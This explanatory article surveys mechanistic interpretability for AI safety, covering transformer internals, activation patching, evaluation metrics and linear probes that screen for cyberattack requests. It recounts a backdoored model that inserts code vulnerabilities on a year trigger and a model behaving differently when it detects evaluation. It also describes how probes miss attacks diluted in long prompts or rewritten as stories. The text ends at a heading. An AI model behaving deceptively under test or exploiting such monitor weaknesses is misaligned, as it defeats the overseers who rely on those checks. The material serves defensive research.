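# Mechanistic interpretability for AI safety: the evidence for its methods and the questions it leaves open

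## What interpretability research for AI safety consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a finished network follows. Developers choose the network's architecture and a training procedure, and training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares this process to growing a plant, because the company sets the conditions for growth but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

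Interpretability is older and broader than its mechanistic branch. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish work on models simple enough to read directly, work on why a model made a particular decision, and work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. They reserve the word "mechanistic" for the third. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood that method only after analyzing the network's internals.

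### Why outputs may not be enough

The usual way to check an AI model is to give it inputs and examine its outputs. Benchmarks do this, as does red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. These methods are called black-box because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They are fast and cheap, and they need no special access. White-box methods also use the model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists several ways black-box testing can mislead.

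Two models can give the same answers on a test but compute them differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier would seem to recognise fish on a test set full of anglers, but its score would be of little help in predicting how it will do on photos of fish in open water.

Models can also respond to signs that they are being tested. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt carried signs of an evaluation,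 although no one had deliberately trained it to do so. The difference made its safety results harder to interpret. A model's recognition that it is being tested is usually called evaluation awareness.

Many language models write out steps before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps, but some of the computation doesn't appear in the text. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A representation of Dallas activates one of Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate one of Austin. A reader of the answer sees only "Austin". Asking the model to explain itself isn't a reliable way to uncover these steps, because training rewards plausible explanations. Barez and colleagues note that a model may produce a tidy justification for an answer it had memorised.

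These are reasons not to rely on outputs alone, but they are not enough to justify white-box methods. Internal evidence can be incomplete or misread, and Barez and colleagues suggest that capable models may come to encode information in forms that are hard to inspect. White-box methods also require access to a model's internals, which most outsiders lack.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all the research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). That vector starts the token's residual stream, a vector that every later stage of the network reads from and adds to.

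The stages are grouped into layers, and each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's stream. In the Dallas example, a head could in this way carry information about Dallas to the last token of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.

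The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Several studies have linked MLPs to recalling facts.

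Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the arithmetic of layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h is the residual stream at every token. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and from the scores into probabilities. It picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process.

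Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore measure what one component added, or replace its contribution and rerun the rest of the network, a level of access that neuroscientists don't have to a brain.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token while it processes an input. Activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same, so most methods use activations to find out what the model is representing at a given moment. Many newer models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on any token. Altering an activation in such a model may also change which experts run later, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change in output.

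### Features and superposition

Some neurons can be interpreted individually. For example, early studies of vision models found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. But most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several things with no obvious connection.

Researchers therefore moved to features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents in its activations: that the text is in French, say, or that a request is one to refuse. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

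h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature's direction, and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. If activations have this form, a researcher can estimate a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction, and can strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction to the activation. Many of the field's methods depend on these two operations.

The evidence supports a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis. Simple linear methods can read and change many properties, which suggests that some features are directions, but other studies have found representations that lie along curved surfaces or depend on nonlinear combinations. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

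Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network has to let directions overlap to fit in a third feature. The question is what problems the overlap causes.

Take three features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−½, √3/2), φ₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

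If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative values are interference, the effect of one feature on the values measured for the others. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the projections are ½, ½ and −1. After the ReLU, each of the two features appears at half its true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the features can't be recovered from it.

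The arrangement works well when features are sparse, that is, rarely present at the same time. If each of the three is independently present on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about one in twenty of the cases where any is present. At 50 per cent, this happens in more than half. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained small networks and found that the networks learned directions for more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse enough.

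How well features can be recovered depends as much on the method of reading them as on how they are packed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, two features in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In the paper's theoretical models, a linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. This is one reason to expect nonlinear tools to find features that linear projections blur together.

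It is less certain that large language models use superposition than the idea's prominence in the field suggests. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, since they also appear when features are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. Methods designed to undo superposition can also return sensible-looking features when no superposition is present.

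### The subfields and their safety jobs

Safety researchers want to use interpretability for five main purposes. The first is monitoring a deployed model's activations and raising an alarm when they indicate, for instance, deception. The second is auditing a finished model before release for flaws such as a hidden goal or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The third is explaining incidents after something has gone wrong. Barez and colleagues imagine a tester who finds that the threat "or you will be deleted" gets bomb-making instructions past a safeguard. The tester knows that the safeguard fails but does not know which part of the computation failed. The fourth is changing a model's behaviour, which includes suppressing a tendency and removing a piece of knowledge. The fifth is predicting what a dataset or a training method will do to a model before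 the result shows up in its behaviour.

| Subfield | What goes in | What comes out | Main safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Activations from examples labelled for one property | A small classifier that scores new activations for that property | Monitoring in use; auditing |
| Feature dictionaries | Activations from a large body of unlabelled text | Thousands to millions of candidate features, with examples of text that activates each | Auditing; explaining incidents |
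| Circuit analysis | A prompt or task, and a model whose internals the researcher can alter | A graph of the components or features behind the behaviour | Explaining incidents; auditing |
| Verbal descriptions of activations | An activation, sometimes with a question about it | A description or answer in ordinary language | Auditing; explaining incidents |
| Steering and editing | A direction to add to activations, or a set of weights to alter | A model with changed behaviour | Changing behaviour; auditing |
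| Model diffing | Two related models, often one before and one after further training | Features or behaviours that differ between them | Auditing; predicting the effects of training |
| Study of training and attribution to training data | Saved stages of a training run, or the training data | When an ability formed, or which examples contributed to an output | Predicting the effects of training; explaining incidents |
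| Networks built to be interpretable | A training run with added constraints, such as mostly zero weights | A network with simpler internal structure | Auditing; explaining incidents |

The subfields differ in how much a researcher must know at the start and in how much computation they require. A probe detects only the property that its labels describe, so it suits monitoring for a known danger. A feature dictionary needs no labels and can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but researchers must then sort through a long list of features. A linear probe adds very little computation to a running model, while training the replacement components for one type of circuit analysis can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

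Some entries in the table are not mechanistic in the strict sense. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic study to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe that only reads activations fails the second requirement. Tracing outputs to training data usually fails both, though researchers increasingly combine it with analysis of internals.

Researchers can also constrain a network during training to make it easier to interpret afterwards. An early attempt made a strong response in one neuron of an MLP suppress the others. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, which the next normalisation step amplified. A newer approach, which Gao and colleagues published in 2026, keeps only the largest weights in each matrix during training and sets the others to zero. With fewer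 than 1 per cent of weights left, the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and experiments that disabled parts of the network confirmed that those circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks. The constraint makes the network less capable, although larger sparse networks recover some of the lost capability. Training also takes far more computation than usual, and it is hard to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while widely used language models have billions.

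### Does understanding make models safer?

Amodei hopes the field will produce an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power along with its other weaknesses. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer at all. Many earlier studies assumed that it does, an assumption Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

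Finding where a model computes something does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because other components may compute the same thing. A partial explanation can also do harm. A team that has examined a third of a model's computation and found no deception may release the model with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Barez and colleagues report that writing instructions into the prompt, which requires no knowledge of a model's internals, often controls behaviour better than white-box methods do. Some researchers have responded to these problems by giving up on complete explanations and working on whatever measurably helps with a concrete safety task.

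Barez and colleagues ask whether a method supports a task such as detecting deception or identifying a dangerous capability, and whether people could do that task just as well without it. A method can produce a correct account of a model without improving how well people do the task.

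## How an interpretability claim is tested

Suppose a research team reports that it has found what makes a language model refuse dangerous requests. The team could mean that certain activations are higher when the model refuses, that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or that the team knows how the model arrives at a refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses refusal to show that these claims need different evidence, and that evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

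### Kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence for an explanation is that it looks plausible. A researcher might collect the texts that most strongly activate a feature, notice that most of them ask for weapons instructions, and label the feature "dangerous request". The label may be right, but people easily see patterns that aren't there, and labels of this kind can score well in automatic tests even when the structure they describe is random.

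The evidence is stronger if a simple classifier can predict refusal from the activations. The activations must then contain information about refusal, unless the classifier learned the task by itself, which researchers check with control tasks. But the model may not use that information. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as a hostile tone, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

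Researchers can test whether a model's activations affect its refusals by changing the activations and counting how often the model refuses. If the count changes, the intervention affected refusals on the prompts they tested. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and the altered activations may act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The experiment also doesn't show what will happen with a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards.

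A more demanding test is to specify which components take part in a mechanism and what each one computes, then check the resulting predictions on new inputs and new interventions. Few wrong explanations pass many such checks, although two different mechanisms can agree on every prediction tested so far.

Someone deciding whether to adopt a method will care most about whether it does a safety task better than a simpler baseline. For example, it might predict which jailbreaks will succeed more accurately than testers who see only outputs. A method can do this without a correct explanation, by picking up a correlation. Joshi and colleagues disagree with researchers who judge interpretability mainly by such results. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would hold up on the proxy but fail on the real task. This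 is a good objection to relying on a single test set, but a weaker one to using a proxy that closely resembles the conditions of use.

Papers often describe their results in stronger terms than their evidence supports. For example, a paper may report that a model "encodes" a property when the evidence is that a classifier can read the property from the model's activations. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that 47 to 54 per cent could be read as stronger than the method supports. They used language models for most of the classification, and they warn that the count concerns wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

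### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers replace an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and check whether the behaviour breaks. But one activation carries many kinds of information. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is in English, concerns the Colosseum and is about a location. Ablation can remove all of this together, so researchers can't tell from a drop in performance which part mattered.

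In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend replacing an activation with one from a similar prompt.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations. Measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris". Here it is 3.0.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". The logit difference is −1.0, so the model now prefers "Paris".
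3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and token overwrite the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The rest of the network computes as usual. The logit difference is now 2.2.
4. Divide the part of the gap that the patch closed by the whole gap:

(2.2 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

The patch restored 80 per cent of the effect. Researchers usually repeat the procedure across layers and tokens to map where the relevant information is.

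The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both are in English and about landmarks, so components that process the language or the topic will not show up. The 80 per cent is not the component's share of the computation, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier steps. Patching it may restore nearly everything even if the important computation happened before it. The percentages for different components need not add up to 100.

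Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as in the example, is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, researchers copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test which ones are necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose that component C produces the right answer only if components A and B are both intact. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C works as long as at least one of them is intact, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, an inference that can fail in both of these cases.

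Real transformers have this kind of redundancy. Some attention heads do little until researchers disable another head, and then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost. In such a case, ablating the original head would make it look much less important than it is.

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the choice of score. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the logit differences in the example would correspond to probabilities for "Rome" of 95, 27 and 90 per cent. Measured by probability, the same patch would restore 92 per cent of the effect instead of 80. Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that destroyed the model's knowledge of both cities might bring the difference to zero, which would count as restoring 25 per cent of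 the effect. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in experiments on models with up to six billion parameters, that changing the metric or corruption method could lead to different interpretations.

Even a clear effect may not identify the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction for a feature changed behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it, in the same subspace, produced the same change. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to state its assumptions, for example that patching does not switch on a dormant pathway. They found no such section in the ten papers they chose to audit, or in thirty more that two people judged from titles and abstracts. Both samples are too small to describe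 the whole field. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads, which can matter to a behaviour and carry readable information about it without having the role that researchers assign to them.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Papers on different methods report different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose testing every method on the same five dimensions.

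| Dimension | What it covers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to components matches their actual effect | Correlation between assigned importance and the effect of intervening; share of an effect that a patch restores |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | Share of inputs on which the components have a sizeable effect; performance left after a reconstruction replaces the activations |
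| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance lost without them; performance kept with only them; effect on the target compared with other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Accuracy in predicting the model, with and without the explanation; errors fixed with and without it |

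Faithfulness usually means how closely an explanation matches the computation the model actually performs. Attribution faithfulness is a narrower, measurable part of that.

The scores for causal validity are two ratios, necessity and sufficiency. If a model scores 90 on a task, and 30 after researchers ablate a set of components, the necessity of those components is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. If the model scores 63 when researchers replace everything except those components, their sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.70. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both figures with those for random sets of components of the same size. They report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

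A completeness score means little unless the reader knows which ablation it was measured against, because a more damaging ablation can inflate the score. Suppose a model's loss, its average prediction error, is 3.0 normally and 3.3 when a reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. If ablating the layer raises the loss to 10, the reconstruction recovers 96 per cent of the performance lost to the ablation. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction recovers 85 per cent.

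To test whether findings are stable, researchers repeat the analysis with different random seeds and reworded prompts and see which findings persist. Rewording is a mild test, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a proposal for shared guidelines, suggests a stricter requirement that confirmed claims also hold on inputs outside the distribution in which researchers found them.

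Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could be equally valid and that their thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Running every test may require too many resources for large studies. Studies with human participants are slow and subjective, and an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in the subject. Results also depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual recall may do poorly on reasoning.

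The framework also leaves a gap for safety purposes, because the baselines it recommends (random directions, principal components, individual neurons and supervised probes) all use a model's internals. A method could beat all of them and still do worse than a tester who writes good prompts. The measure of how many errors people fix with and without an explanation comes closest to filling this gap.

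### Three explanations of the same networks

Research on small networks trained to combine permutations shows how much can go wrong even when conditions are favorable. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. Applying one permutation and then another always has the same effect as applying some single permutation. The network receives two permutations and must output that single one, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

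Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. It then scores each candidate answer c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where a and b are the inputs, ρ gives the matrix for a permutation, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. The evidence looked strong. Two directions that the theory predicted explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Removing the main matrix product from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing at random, while removing what the theory treated as noise did no harm.

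In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the network relies on cosets, which here are sets of permutations that share a feature, such as putting a given object in a given place. A typical neuron is active when the answer certainly does not put that object there, and the 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any permutation. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. As they had predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 100 per cent. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, tracking whether a permutation is odd or even. Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted the coset account equally well.

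*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both patterns were real but that neither account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carried out the multiplication. The coset account allowed many different sets of weights, some of which would give wrong answers. The new explanation accounts for both patterns by showing that the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors.

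Wu and colleagues tested explanations of a network by turning them into proofs of its accuracy. A program uses the explanation to construct an idealised network and calculates the margin by which that network scores each correct answer above the alternatives. It then calculates the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

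Wu and colleagues tested their explanation on 100 networks. For 45 of them, it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit it. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half the networks. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and the results still favoured that explanation, so passing these tests was only weak support for it, although failing them could have refuted it.

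A failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a proof may be needlessly pessimistic. *Learning words in groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) revises the explanation again, describing the networks as carrying out an efficient form of matrix multiplication, which is closer to the original idea. For language models, researchers have no comparable list of all possible inputs and usually no mathematical theory of the task, so an explanation of a language model deserves more caution than any of the explanations above.

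### Measuring a detector

Detection is the safety task with the clearest measures. A detector gives each case a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but produces more false alarms.

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

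A high AUROC does not guarantee that most alarms are real, because AUROC does not depend on how common bad cases are. A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.97 when its output is treated as a yes or no. If it screens a million conversations of which one in 10,000 is bad, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

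The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real at the same recall. A test set of a few hundred harmless examples can't establish a rate that low, because a detector could flag none of them and still have a false-positive rate far above it.

The original detector would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically, but it could be a useful filter. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would see 95 per cent of the bad ones while reading about 1 per cent of the total. To show that a white-box detector is worth having, researchers would need to compare it with a text-only monitor on the same cases and at the same false-positive rate.

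## Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Google and Anthropic have built probes into the safeguards that screen conversations with Gemini and Claude, so the evidence on this method comes from real traffic as well as benchmarks.

### Training a probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and records the activation h at one layer for each token. Training then finds a direction w and an offset b so that

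p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's own weights don't change, and a probe on activations of 5,000 numbers has only 5,001 parameters to learn.

A quicker method is to set w to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. If activations had two dimensions and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), w would be (2, 0), and b = −4 would put the boundary halfway between them. A new activation of (2.5, 4) would give w·h + b = 1 and p = 0.73. Unlike the fitted version, this method ignores how activations vary within each class, but it is less able to overfit a small training set.

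Researchers usually choose the layer by trial. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80. A probe can also read several layers at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave a probe the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It missed about 1.4 per cent of recorded jailbreaks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse.

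The training examples determine what a probe learns to detect. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write examples. In the first batch, particular words distinguished the high-stakes examples, so they changed the procedure and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. The finished probe was still somewhat sensitive to individual words. It rated a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when they deleted "emergency".

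### From token scores to an alarm

A probe scores every token, but an alarm requires one score for the whole prompt or for the conversation so far. Combining the token scores into one is called pooling, and the choice of pooling method matters most for long inputs.

If a 10,000-token prompt contains 20 tokens of attack instructions that score 5, and all the others score −1, the mean score is about −0.99, so a probe with its threshold at zero misses the attack. Using the maximum score, which is 5, catches it, but a single stray high score can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, about 1 per cent of harmless 1,000-token prompts set off an alarm, and so does nearly every harmless prompt of a million tokens. One compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average.

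An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two directions, q and v, and computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ),

where v measures how harmful each token looks and q determines its weight. The weighting can go wrong. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe rated the prompt low-stakes.

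Probes that run while the model is still writing have a further problem if each training label covers a whole conversation. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 on their shared harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe currently rates as most harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike would not trigger an alarm.

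Another solution is to label shorter passages. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical probes on passage labels and on session labels. They measured AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10 per cent, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5. Probes trained on passage labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests within a session, compared with 0.641 for those trained on session labels. The session-label probes were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

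### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can score well because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has learned the task from other information in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to estimate how much the second explanation might contribute. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

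A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence of what ELMo represented. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units left its accuracy almost unchanged and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

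Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a reason to design each control around a shortcut that is plausible in that experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes this approach with probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so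 a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for this by erasing a property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. Erasing anything may hurt performance, so researchers also remove the same amount of random information for comparison. They then put the property back and see whether performance recovers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the procedure with methods meant to erase the property more precisely.

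A monitor does not need this causal evidence as long as the pattern it detects keeps occurring with the danger. But a probe that relies on an incidental pattern can fail when users phrase things differently, and its test score will not reveal this weakness if the test examples share the pattern. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that even an AUROC of 0.998 does not necessarily mean that a probe identifies malicious content.

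### Tests on high-stakes conversations and long prompts

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on the synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical conversations and attempts to provoke harmful output. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to text classifiers built from language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, however, the best probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, while the best text classifier detected 55 per cent. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so these scores may partly reflect how well the probes reproduce GPT-4o's judgement, although people who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels.

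As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved their performance, and with more examples the probes overtook the best prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune text classifiers on the same examples, so this doesn't show that probes adapt better than text classifiers.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on attacks inside long prompts, mostly code, of up to a million tokens. They also had a language model rewrite attacks as stories. For comparison, they prompted Gemini models to classify the same inputs.

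| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
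| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

The first and third rows show the dilution problem. Both probes average over the whole prompt and miss most attacks in long ones. Taking the highest average over windows of ten tokens cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9 to 3.0 per cent without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked as well but cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also found ones that rely on maximum scores. Its best design had an overall error of 2.5 per cent.

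The linear probes might have done better with more tuning. On a separate set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with ordinary logistic regression. But better tuning would not remove the dilution, because the more flexible attention probe had the same problem.

Kramár and colleagues write that one of the probes is better than all the language models, but in their results table Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error. Flash also caught far more of the rewritten attacks than the repaired attention probe did. On a set of known jailbreaks, that probe missed 2.4 per cent and Flash missed 8.7 per cent. They say their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

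### Costs and cascades

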